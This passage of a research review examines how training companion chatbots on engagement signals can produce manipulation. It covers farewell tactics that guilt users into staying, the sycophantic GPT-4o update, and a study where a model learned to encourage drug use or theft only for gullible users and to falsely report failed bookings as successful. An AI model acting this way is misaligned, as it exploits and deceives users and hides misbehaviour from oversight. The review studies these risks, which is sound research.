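The repeat experiment gives the clearest evidence on enjoyment. "One more thing" raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 points out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, that looks more like moreishness than value. But according to the mediation estimates, curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of the extra time, so people must have had other reasons to stay. One was probably politeness, since it is rude to leave when someone has more to say.

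The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to one of the tactics. About 43% of these participants answered politely, 31% kept chatting out of curiosity and 15% reacted with discomfort or annoyance. Three-quarters of them repeated that they were leaving. De Freitas (2026) adds in a talk abstract that people who suspect manipulation are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

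These replies show the problem with counting a reply as a success. Someone who types "You can't stop me" and closes the app has still sent another message, so Chai's continuation label with K = 1 and Meta's continuation signal would both count the chatbot's attempt to stop them as engaging. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to score all five tactics highly.

Selecting for retention might remove the cruder tactics. Restraint and emotional neglect raised people's intention to quit by 28 and 24 points, so a chatbot that used them often could do badly in a 30-day test. "One more thing" did not raise it, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. It could therefore survive selection on both replies and retention. This is a guess, because the study asked people about an imaginary app and did not track whether anyone came back.

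### Where the farewell tactics come from

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues does not establish whether the apps behave this way because of optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. The behaviour could also come from the character descriptions that users write, or from fiction in the model's original training text, where lovers often beg each other to stay.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Flourish's clean record as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. The record shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics, but not that the other five companies chose them, because Flourish differs from them in other ways. It focuses on wellness and mental health, operates as a public benefit corporation (a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit), and was the only one of the six that sold no premium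 extras at the time of the audit.

Chai has the clearest public record of training on user behaviour, yet it had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five apps. If training on replies were the main cause of these farewells, Chai would probably have had one of the highest shares. This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers reached Chai through its programming interface, where the models and characters may differ from those in the app.

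### Training an assistant to earn hearts

A better way to identify the effect of training is to train the same model with and without a user signal. Han and colleagues did this with Meta AI. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) given to a reward model that predicts heart reactions. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3).

In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with a middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with the strongest weight received 28% more. If the starting rate was the usual 0.1% of messages, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The most visible change the researchers saw when they read the responses was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. Predicted scores for helpfulness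 and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the one with the strongest weight.

This is good evidence that training on user approval can make a chatbot more cheerful. However, the signal was hearts given to an assistant, and a different signal can have the opposite effect. For example, over-optimising for hearts produced needless goodbyes, but training on replies should discourage all goodbyes.

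A company could get a similar result without training on hearts, by using the reward model to choose which versions to release. The model's average scores for ten earlier versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often they received hearts in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, but warn that it mainly captures positive tone and needs other checks alongside it. Without those checks, choosing releases this way would favour more cheerful versions.

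### The changing tone of Meta's characters

Meta's AI characters became more cheerful too. Over 15 versions, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, according to Nie and colleagues. A language model classified the responses, and its standards are hard to determine. By another of Meta's measures, 92.6% of the final version's responses were not preachy, which conflicts with the 18% figure unless the two measures use different definitions of "preachy".

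It is unclear whether the pursuit of engagement caused these changes. Annotators chose the responses they found more engaging, and people may well find warmth more engaging than a lecture. But Meta also tracked preachiness as a fault, so its engineers may have reduced it on purpose. Seven of the 15 versions came before the public launch, so ordinary users' behaviour can't explain the whole trend. Meta tested image generation separately but not tone, so its A/B tests don't show how much the warmer tone contributed to engagement.

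### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users. More worryingly, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI partly blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added to training. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

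Before release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but good results in A/B tests persuaded the company to launch it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The A/B tests had the same flaw as the training signal, since both relied on what users liked at the time. Public complaints revealed the problem.

The episode is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment with hearts, because OpenAI's explanation is retrospective and does not compare versions of the update with and without the thumbs data. It is more relevant to companion apps in one respect, because it shows a flattering model winning the kind of live test that Chai, Meta and Character.AI use to compare versions. Companion apps may be less likely to get the complaints, since people who chat with an adoring boyfriend chatbot may have chosen it for the adoration, while people who ask ChatGPT to check their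 work have a reason to resent empty praise.

### Manipulating a small minority

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the possibility that a chatbot misbehaves only with the people who reward it for doing so. Such behaviour is harder to notice than flattery that annoys most users.

They started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round of training:

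1. The chatbot talked to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the chatbot's responses.
3. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down.

The next round used conversations with the new version, which created a feedback loop like the one suspected on companion platforms, except that the users were simulated and their tastes stayed fixed.

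At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, the chatbot encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told customers that failed bookings had gone through, because they gave bad ratings when they heard about errors.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even when these were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose that encouragement gains one point of feedback from an exploitable user and loses one point from anybody else, and that a share g of users are exploitable. The change in average feedback is:

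Encourage everyone: g − (1 − g) = −0.96 when g = 0.02

Encourage only exploitable users: g = +0.02

The second figure is positive no matter how small the group is, as long as the chatbot can identify its members. In the simulation, the chatbot could identify them because the background information it received implied that they were gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist.

Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

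The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers made up the vulnerable users, and a language model decided what those users would reward. The experiment shows what a chatbot can learn if such people exist and give that feedback, but it can't show how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for a chatbot to learn this behaviour, and they cite Chai's method as a real example of training on users' feedback.

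The conversation so far gives a companion chatbot many cues about the user. In the farewell experiment, one person answered Jessie's pleading with "You have been more than enough", while another told her that she would stop existing when they left. Training on replies or return visits could in principle teach a chatbot to plead only with people like the first. The audit of farewells could not have detected this, because every conversation was new and the same program played every user. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such targeting on a real companion app.

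### When engaging responses are simply better

People also stay because a chatbot is good. Many of the changes that Nie and colleagues report would be improvements for users whether or not they raised engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Over all 15 versions, needless refusals in users' conversations fell from more than 20% to under 5%, and unreadable walls of text became less than half as common. The model got worse at mathematics, scoring 50.5% on a standard test where the original Llama scored 68%, but few people will notice that during romantic roleplay.

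Warmth can also benefit users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers and Stefano Puntoni, found that talking to a companion made people less lonely and attributed this largely to feeling heard. A reward model that favours attentive responses because lonely users come back for them would help those users. Even on Meta AI, predicted hearts tended to rise with helpfulness and conflicted more sharply with safety.

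So a chatbot can increase engagement without manipulating users. The farewell experiments suggest a practical way to tell the difference, by asking users whether they expect to enjoy more of the conversation as well as measuring whether they continue it. "One more thing" failed that test because people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy the conversation any more. A chatbot that gets better at playing a pirate should pass.

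## Who stays and who supplies the data

On 25 October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations in which the user had written at least once. According to the appendix by Irvine and colleagues, half had ten or fewer messages, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because so much of the data comes from so few conversations, a change in the mix of light and heavy users can change the data substantially, even if no one's behavior changes.

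### A few very long conversations

The longest 0.1% of Chai's conversations, about 531 of them, contained at least 2.7 million messages in total. That is at least as many as the shortest half, about 265,500 conversations, which together contained at most 2.7 million.

These figures describe conversations, not people, and one person may have several. The lengths must also include messages from earlier days. Otherwise, even if the chatbot wrote half of the 5,000 messages, the user would have had to write one every 35 seconds for 24 hours.

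Irvine and colleagues compare the long tail to a power law with a slope of −1.8, which means that the number of conversations of length x is proportional to x⁻¹·⁸. Under this law, there are only 0.16 times as many conversations of 1,000 to 10,000 messages as of 100 to 1,000 (10⁻⁰·⁸), but they are ten times as long on average, so together they contain 1.6 times as many messages. Each further tenfold band contains 1.6 times as many messages as the one before. If the law continued for ever, the average length would be infinite, because a power law has a finite mean only if its slope is steeper than −2.

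Any real sample still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average can vary enormously from one sample to the next. One group in an A/B test might win because it happened to contain a few more very long conversations. Chai therefore calculated its average only from conversations of up to 100 messages.

Irvine and colleagues give a slightly different reason for the cap. They note that the variance of such a power law is undefined, and write that the sample average therefore fails to converge on the true one. That is right for a slope of −1.8, but between −2 and −3 the average does converge, though slowly. The difference may matter because the −1.8 line is only an illustration. Chai's own percentages fall by a factor of 12 between 500 and 5,000 messages, whereas a slope of −1.8 would give a factor of 6.3. A factor of 12 corresponds to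 a slope of about −2.1, or between −1.9 and −2.4 allowing for rounding. The true average may well be finite, but it would still be hard to measure.

Chai applied the cap to its metric but apparently not to its training data, since Irvine and colleagues describe no limit on the rows from a single conversation. Each response fills one row, so a conversation with 500 responses supplies 100 times as much data as one with five. Chai could have trained its reward model largely on conversations it excluded from its main metric.

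The continuation label distorts the data further. With K = 1, each conversation gets one 0, at its end, so 1s make up 80% of the labels in a conversation with five responses and 99% in one with 100. If heavy users mostly play out romances, a reward model can predict the label fairly well just by recognising a romance, much as Meta's signal models could by recognising the type of use.

### When badly served users leave

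A platform also loses data when people leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on the users who remain. In its example, a speech recogniser makes more errors with some accents. Speakers with those accents stop using it, so the next model has less data from them and may serve them even worse.

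In their model, each group of users k changes in size from one period to the next:

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

- λₖ is the number of users in the group.
- Rₖ is the group's average loss, or how badly the current model serves it.
- ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.
- bₖ is the number of new arrivals.

The company trains each new model to minimise the average loss over all current users, so a larger group has more influence on it.

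Even a fair balance can be unstable under these rules. Suppose a companion app has two equally large groups of users, one that wants gentle characters (−1) and one that wants harsh ones (+1). The model must use a single point between them, and each group's loss is the squared distance from that point to what the group wants. The best compromise is 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. If retention is e^(−loss), 37% of each group stays.

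If, by chance, one group is 1% above its equal share and the other 1% below, the model moves slightly towards the larger group, and more of that group's members then stay. While the imbalance is small, each round multiplies it by 3/e ≈ 1.10, so after one round it is about 1.1%. Eventually the model suits one group and not the other, although nobody's taste has changed.

A companion chatbot doesn't have to compromise this much, because it reads the character's description and the conversation and can be gentle in one chat and harsh in another. The danger is greater when the model can't tell the groups apart or has too little data from one of them to learn what that group likes.

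Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They trained text-prediction systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then had 1,000 online workers use the systems to copy out tweets in one of the two dialects. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the groups would grow or shrink.

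A training method that gives extra weight to badly served examples raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 under ordinary training to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%. The method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. The experiment is good evidence that the training mix affects whether people say they would stay, but nobody actually left, and the later rounds were only simulated.

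### How heavy users come to dominate

Heavy users can come to dominate the data without any learning. In an invented cohort of 1,000 new users, 900 are light users who each send 5 messages a day, and 10% of them are still active a month later. The other 100 are heavy users who each send 100 messages a day, and 60% of them stay.

| | Light users' daily messages | Heavy users' daily messages | Heavy users' share |
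|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 × 5 = 4,500 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 69% |
| A month later | 90 × 5 = 450 | 60 × 100 = 6,000 | 93% |

Everyone who stays sends as many messages as before. But a company that trained on the second month's messages would learn almost entirely from a group that made up a tenth of the original cohort.

New arrivals weaken the effect. If another 1,000 people with the same habits join every month, each group settles at bₖ/(1 − ν), which gives 1,000 light users and 250 heavy ones. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) tracks the ratio between the sizes of such groups. In this example, the ratio of light to heavy users falls from nine to one at sign-up to four to one in the settled population, but the heavy users send 83% of the messages.

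A gym would show the same sorting, because keen members stay longer and come more often. A high concentration of use is therefore not evidence of a feedback loop. A loop starts only if a model trained on these messages changes the retention rates. Suppose the next model suits heavy users better, so their retention rises to 70% and light users' retention falls to 5%. The population then settles at about 947 light and 333 heavy users, and heavy users' share of messages rises from 83% to 88%.

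Retaining more light users, by contrast, barely changes the data, because they send so few messages. If their retention rose by 14%, as in Character.AI's reported tests, it would go from 10% to 11.4% in the example, and heavy users' share of messages would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The effect would be larger if the company gave each person equal weight.

### Averages that rise when people leave

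Suppose that an A/B test has 100 users on the old version, of whom half send 2 messages during the week and half send 20. The average is 11. Another 100 similar users get the new version, but 25 of the light users dislike its greeting and leave without writing anything. The remaining 75 behave exactly like their counterparts in the other group, and their average is 14:

(25 × 2 + 50 × 20) / 75 = 14

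The company would see a gain of 27%, although nobody is talking more and total messages have fallen from 1,100 to 1,050.

Meta's engagement depth has this weakness because it leaves out inactive users. Its engagement breadth includes them, so it is a useful check. Suppose that light users who write at all do so on one of the seven days, and heavy users on five.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
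|---|---|---|
| Depth (messages per active user) | 11 | 14 |
| Breadth (average share of days active) | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| Messages per user in the group | 11 | 10.5 |

If depth rises while breadth falls, light users may be dropping out. Of the versions that Nie and colleagues tested after launch, only version 8 shows this pattern, and both of its changes are within the margin of error. Version 13 had the largest gain in depth, but its breadth also rose, so the loss of light users alone can't explain that gain.

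Users can still leave without lowering breadth. If the 50 heavy users in the example were active for half a day more on average, breadth would return to 42.9% even though a quarter of the group had gone. The loss would show in the share of users who were active at least once, which falls from 100% to 75%. Breadth also excludes people who left before the test began, because Meta analyses only users it logged as exposed to the versions during the test.

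### Frequent visitors in short tests

Short tests miss many light users. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on a given day. A one-day test includes about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users.

A user who visits with probability p on any given day appears in a test of k days with probability

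1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Someone who opens an app on one day in 30 has a 21% chance of appearing in a seven-day test like Meta's. Under fairly general conditions, the resulting bias is inversely proportional to the length of the test, so a company has to run a test twice as long to halve the bias.

For a measure such as messages per user, this bias exaggerates the effect of a new version but doesn't reverse it. The one-day test of the website would overstate the average effect by a third, since it divides the same total change among 150 people instead of 200. With votes, the bias can change the result. If all the heavy users preferred version B and all the light users preferred version A, opinion would be evenly split, but B would win the one-day test by two to one.

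Chai's newer three-hour ratings are more exposed to this problem than its old 30-day tests, which counted new users even if they visited only once.

Wang and colleagues propose a correction that recalculates the result with each day left out in turn and uses the differences to estimate the bias. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary method's estimate was 0.022 too high and the corrected one was 0.002 too low. But the correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, which Wang and colleagues say is true of most online experiments in their experience. This is a poor assumption for a companion platform trying to make people return, and it is clearly false for Meta's version 14, which made people active on more days.

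### Romance in Meta's training sample

A company can also change the mix of prompts when it chooses which ones to train on. Meta wanted its reinforcement learning to concentrate on prompts that the chatbot handled badly. A common method is to pick the prompts whose responses get the lowest average score from the reward model. When Nie and colleagues tried this, it over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. If such prompts made up 10% of users' conversations, they would have filled about 40% of the sample.

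Role-play and romance apparently looked difficult because those conversations ran long, and Meta's reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations. Meta had trained the model to compare responses to the same prompt, so its scores were not comparable between prompts.

Meta's solution was to look at how much the scores varied. Suppose three responses to a long romance score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three responses to a short joke score 2, 4 and 6. The romance seems harder because its average is lower, but the joke's scores vary more. The chatbot sometimes does well on the joke and sometimes badly, so it has something to learn there. Nie and colleagues don't say whether any released version was trained on the skewed sample. They still list low scores alongside high variance as a reason to choose a prompt, so Meta may not have abandoned the old rule entirely.

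Extra romantic prompts give a chatbot more training in romance, as scored by the reward model, but don't necessarily make it more romantic in other conversations. If it improves at romance and not elsewhere, people who want romance have more reason to stay, and the next sample of users' conversations will contain more of it.

Meta's 3% limit on each character works in the other direction, since a character that attracts 15% of conversations supplies at most 3% of the sample. But 34 characters would be enough to fill the sample, and they could all be the same type, such as jealous boyfriends. The limit also doesn't apply to users, and the main constraints that Nie and colleagues list don't cap how much data one person can supply. Meta does monitor the type of use and the length of conversations, partly to balance first impressions against "power user retention".

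### Whose behaviour counts most

Heavy users do not have the most influence at every stage. It depends on what the company counts.

| What the company counts | Platform | Who has the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Each chatbot response, as a row of training data | Chai | People with long conversations |
| The end of each conversation, as a 0 | Chai | People who start many conversations, however short |
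| Messages per active user | Meta | Heavy users |
| Share of days active | Meta | People who might come on more days |
| Day-30 retention | Chai | New users who could either stay or leave |

Choosing between chatbot versions by retention may offset some of heavy users' dominance of the training data. People who would return under any version don't affect which version is chosen, and a person who sends one message on day 30 counts as much as one who sends 500. But heavy users still supply most of the examples the company uses to build the next candidate versions.

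Payment can increase their influence further. Chai's subscribers were exempt from its daily message limit, so they could supply far more data than other users. The number of subscribers at the other companies is uncertain. Replika claimed 250,000 subscribers among 2 million total users in March 2023, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). In July 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reported 500,000 subscribers and 2 million active users, and Fortune (2024) repeated both numbers in June 2024. By the company's own count, then, between an eighth and a quarter of users paid. People could make their Replika a romantic partner by paying $69.99 a year, so subscribers probably wanted romance more than other users did.

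Character.AI earned $2.8 million in subscription revenue for August 2026. If we assume subscribers paid an average of $10 a month, about 280,000 people subscribed, or 2.3% of monthly users.

### Whether heavy users are the vulnerable ones

Use of companion apps is uneven. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, 20.2% of respondents had tried an AI companion. Of these, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, while 20.8% used one several times a week and 7.6% every day. If "several times a week" means four days, and everyone who used one less than weekly averaged one day a month, the two groups that used companions most often, 28% of those who had ever tried one, would account for about 83% of the days of use.

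Donated transcripts suggest that activity on Replika is even more concentrated. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 47 Replika conversations with a median of 30 turns and a mean of 564. The shorter half contained less than 3% of the turns. In 98 Character.AI conversations, the median was 32 and the mean only 64. The platforms may differ less than these figures suggest. Nearly every Replika donor gave a single conversation, which might cover months of contact, while Character.AI donors gave about two each. People also chose what to donate, and the researchers removed role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which could have included some of the longest chats.

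Chatbot use can be skewed even without a companion app or vulnerable users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which participants' average daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes, with most towards the lower end.

The heavy users are harder to identify. When Chu and colleagues grouped the Replika transcripts by content, one group consisted of brief introductions and the other of extended venting or role-play. A very long conversation might therefore come from someone in distress or from someone who enjoys writing fiction. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users and ChatGPT users were similar on most personality traits and indicators of mental health. This is some evidence against the idea that companion apps attract mainly troubled people, but it compares the users of two products, not the heavy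 and light users of one. People who use a companion intensively at first are also more likely to be using one a year later. This finding may be more relevant, because any vulnerable people among them would supply data for longer.

The answer makes a large difference to what a company learns. If 10% of the light users and 30% of the heavy users are very lonely in the earlier example, with its settled population of 1,000 light and 250 heavy users, then very lonely people make up 12% of those who sign up and 14% of current users, but send 27% of all messages. If 10% of each group were very lonely, they would send 10% of the messages, however large a share heavy users sent.

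## Emotional dependence among users

Engagement and retention figures can't show whether a user enjoys talking to a chatbot or is unable to stop, so a company may count dependence as a success. Surveys, interviews and donated chats show signs of dependence in some Replika and Character.AI users. These studies can't show how common dependence is, and they didn't test whether training on engagement causes it.

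### Frequent use, attachment and dependence

Suppose Dana often uses a companion chatbot, playing a stowaway to its ship's captain for two hours every evening because she likes writing sea stories. She is attached to the captain if she would miss him. She is dependent on him if she needs him to calm her down after every bad day and finds it hard to cut back.

| Concept | Meaning | Example of a sign |
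|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Spending a lot of time on the app | Hours per day |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Would be sorry if it disappeared |
| Dependence | Difficulty doing without it | Would be restless if unable to use it |
| Problematic use | Use that disrupts the rest of life | Loses sleep or falls behind at school |

Emotional attachment to a chatbot and frequent use of it can occur separately. For example, earlier research on Replika, summarised in *Digital Companionship*, found that people may still value the relationship even when they chat less often.

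Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which they do not consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. This definition leaves open whether overreliance causes harm. The threshold is clearer when people use AI to make decisions, because they have relied on it too much if they accept a wrong answer, whereas emotional support has no right answer to check against.

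*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured dependence with questions adapted from a scale of Facebook addiction. The questions cover salience (the chatbot dominates the user's thoughts), tolerance (the user needs more and more of it) and withdrawal (the user feels bad without it). But someone happily in love would also think about their partner a lot, want to see them more and be upset if forbidden to. None of the paper's sample questions is about whether the user has neglected anything else, so a high score shows a strong attachment but not necessarily any harm.

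The Character.AI surveys by Zhang and colleagues use a different measure, the Chatbot Intensity Scale. Two of its seven questions cover how long people chat each day and how many chatbots they feel able to discuss private matters with. The other five cover attitudes, such as whether people are proud of using chatbots, feel out of touch without them or would be sorry to lose them. The two parts correlated at 0.88 in the 2025 survey, so the researchers combined them into one score. The intensity score therefore mixes frequent use with attachment, and only the question about feeling out of touch comes close to measuring dependence.

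### What users describe

Interviews and forum posts contain the most detailed accounts of attachment. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which Replika users saw their chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt obliged to meet them. Nguyen and colleagues cite other research in which users put the chatbot's needs before their own. The Chatbot Intensity Scale has no question about guilt or obligation, so it would not measure this kind of attachment.

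When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described the loss as the end of a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. These reactions are good evidence of attachment but weaker evidence of dependence, because people also grieve for friends they could live without. To distinguish attachment from dependence, researchers would need to know how these users had coped on days when they didn't use the app.

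*Digital Companionship* includes interviews with 30 heavy users of Replika or ChatGPT. They liked the chatbots' constant availability and endless tolerance as well as their more human qualities. Some were deeply attached to a chatbot even though they denied that it had "real" human qualities.

Such accounts can't show how common an experience is. People who got bored and deleted the app have little reason to post on a Replika forum. *Digital Companionship* recruited only people who used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. A post about loneliness also doesn't show whether the writer was less lonely before installing the app.

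### Signs of overreliance in donated chats

Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance in conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, which left 114 from 110 adults. Three to five people read each transcript and marked the user's messages for 14 behaviours that research has linked to overreliance.

At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts. That figure is easy to misread as the share of users who were dependent.

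| Behaviour | Transcripts | Share of all 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 14 | 72 | 63.2% |
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
| Shares details of private life | 35 | 30.7% |
| Depends on the chatbot for comfort | 16 | 14.0% |
| Lets the chatbot judge emotional matters | 13 | 11.4% |
| Claims that the relationship is exclusive | 5 | 4.4% |
| Expresses no need to talk to other people | 5 | 4.4% |
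| Returns compulsively | 1 | 0.9% |

The most common behaviours were also the most innocent. For example, one user was counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion after asking about its "life as a spy". The behaviours closest to dependence were much rarer, although transcripts are a poor source of evidence for some of them. People who return compulsively may never mention it, and the evidence would be in their login times. Many transcripts were also short. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median chat history covered 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours.

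Like use in general, overreliance was concentrated in a few conversations. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of all the messages marked for it.

The researchers found observable harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). One user was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. Another felt guilty about not spending enough time with a chatbot they said had saved their life. The category also includes milder cases, such as a man who was upset when Replika asked for his name just after he told it about his wife's affair.

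Overreliance and harm often appeared together, partly because their definitions overlap. "Emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms, and the two appeared together 11 times. Nguyen and colleagues stress that their figures do not measure how common these problems are among users in general or show that overreliance caused the harm.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

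The 2025 survey of 1,131 Character.AI users measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users with similar intensity of use, age, gender and relationship status. That appears to be about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found the gap when they identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship or from their donated chats.

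More intense use, by contrast, went with higher well-being. One reason may be that the intensity scale counts pride in using chatbots, and happier people may be prouder of what they do. The link also depended on what people used the chatbots for. In a model that allowed for this difference, well-being rose by 0.30 for each standard deviation of intensity (a measure of the typical spread between people) among those who did not come mainly for companionship. For those who did, the slope was about zero:

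0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

The heaviest companionship users were no worse off than lighter ones. The gap in well-being between companionship users and other users was wider among heavy users because the other heavy users reported higher well-being. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used people's own descriptions to identify companionship, so it may not be reliable.

People with few close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main use of chatbots, and they confided more in them. They also tended to have lower well-being, and using chatbots for companionship did not weaken that link. Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of conversations with high self-disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%.

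These results could mean that using chatbots for companionship makes people unhappier, or that unhappy people seek out companion chatbots. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures chatbot use and unhappiness at the same time.

### The same users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. The sample's recruitment rules and make-up closely match those of the 2025 survey, so the two probably share many participants. When first surveyed, all participants had used the service for more than a month, and about half for more than a year, so the sample excludes people who tried it and left within weeks.

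By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had quit. The table shows how well each of people's answers at the start predicted their behaviour a year later, with the other answers held constant.

| At the start | Intensity a year later | Companionship use a year later | Odds of still using chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher intensity | 0.43 | 0.32 | × 1.95 |
| Companionship as main use | 0.40 | 0.49 | × 1.03 (not significant) |
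| More self-disclosure | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) | × 0.85 (not significant) |

The figure of 0.43 means that someone one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start tended to be 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. Heavy users usually remained heavier users than others, but people's relative intensity often changed. Overall, 75% of the group were still using chatbots. For someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average, the odds ratio of 1.95 nearly doubles the odds of still using them, which would raise that percentage only to about 86%.

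Companionship use didn't predict which users stayed, whether measured by their stated main purpose or by how they described their relationship with the chatbot. On this evidence, Character.AI keeps its more intense users, who are not necessarily those who came for companionship. This is consistent with users being sorted by activity, which skews the training data towards heavy users.

It is less clear whether intense use turns into companionship. The figure of 0.32 suggests it does, but the researchers scored everyone who had quit as zero for companionship, and less intense users were more likely to quit. Some of the link could therefore reflect who quit rather than a change in what the remaining users wanted. Among the 331 people who stayed, the figure falls only slightly, to 0.28. But when the researchers measured companionship from people's own descriptions, leaving out those who quit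 lowers the figure from 0.20 to 0.10, and it is no longer statistically significant.

Among the same 331 people, 173 described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did a year later. The increase could reflect a real change within users, but people also mentioned more kinds of use in general the second time, and the share who described a "supportive companion" rose only slightly, from 40.2% to 42.3%.

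### Who answered the second survey

The loss of 743 participants is a weakness of the study. Nearly all of them, about 60% of the original participants, were no longer active on Prolific, the website where they had been recruited, so the researchers could not contact them again.

Each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start lowered the odds of answering the second survey by about 37%, and each extra standard deviation of well-being lowered them by about 27%. Because intense and happy users were less likely to return, the drops in average scores between the surveys are not good evidence that users became less attached or less happy. The average answer to the question about feeling out of touch without chatbots fell from 3.54 to 2.72 out of 7, and average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41.

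The researchers adjusted their models for the characteristics that predicted whether someone came back. This helps, but it can't fully correct for differences they didn't measure, such as a new job or relationship.

### The link through in-person contact

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots might lower well-being by taking time away from other people. At the second survey, more intense users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

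−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being through its link with in-person contact. If the standard deviation of well-being were 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, this difference would be less than 0.04 points. The indirect associations for companionship use and self-disclosure were about the same size.

The abstract attributes the link between chatbot use and lower well-being mainly to less in-person contact. But for intensity of use, in-person contact accounts for only about 30% of the link. The remainder, −0.06, was not statistically significant, which makes its size uncertain but does not show that it is zero.

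These links are associations, even though the surveys were a year apart. The researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being all in the second survey, and hadn't asked about in-person contact in the first. If someone's relationship ends a month before the second survey, they may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. All three answers would then change as the theory predicts, even if the chatbot has no effect on their well-being. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier doesn't remove this problem, because the breakup came later.

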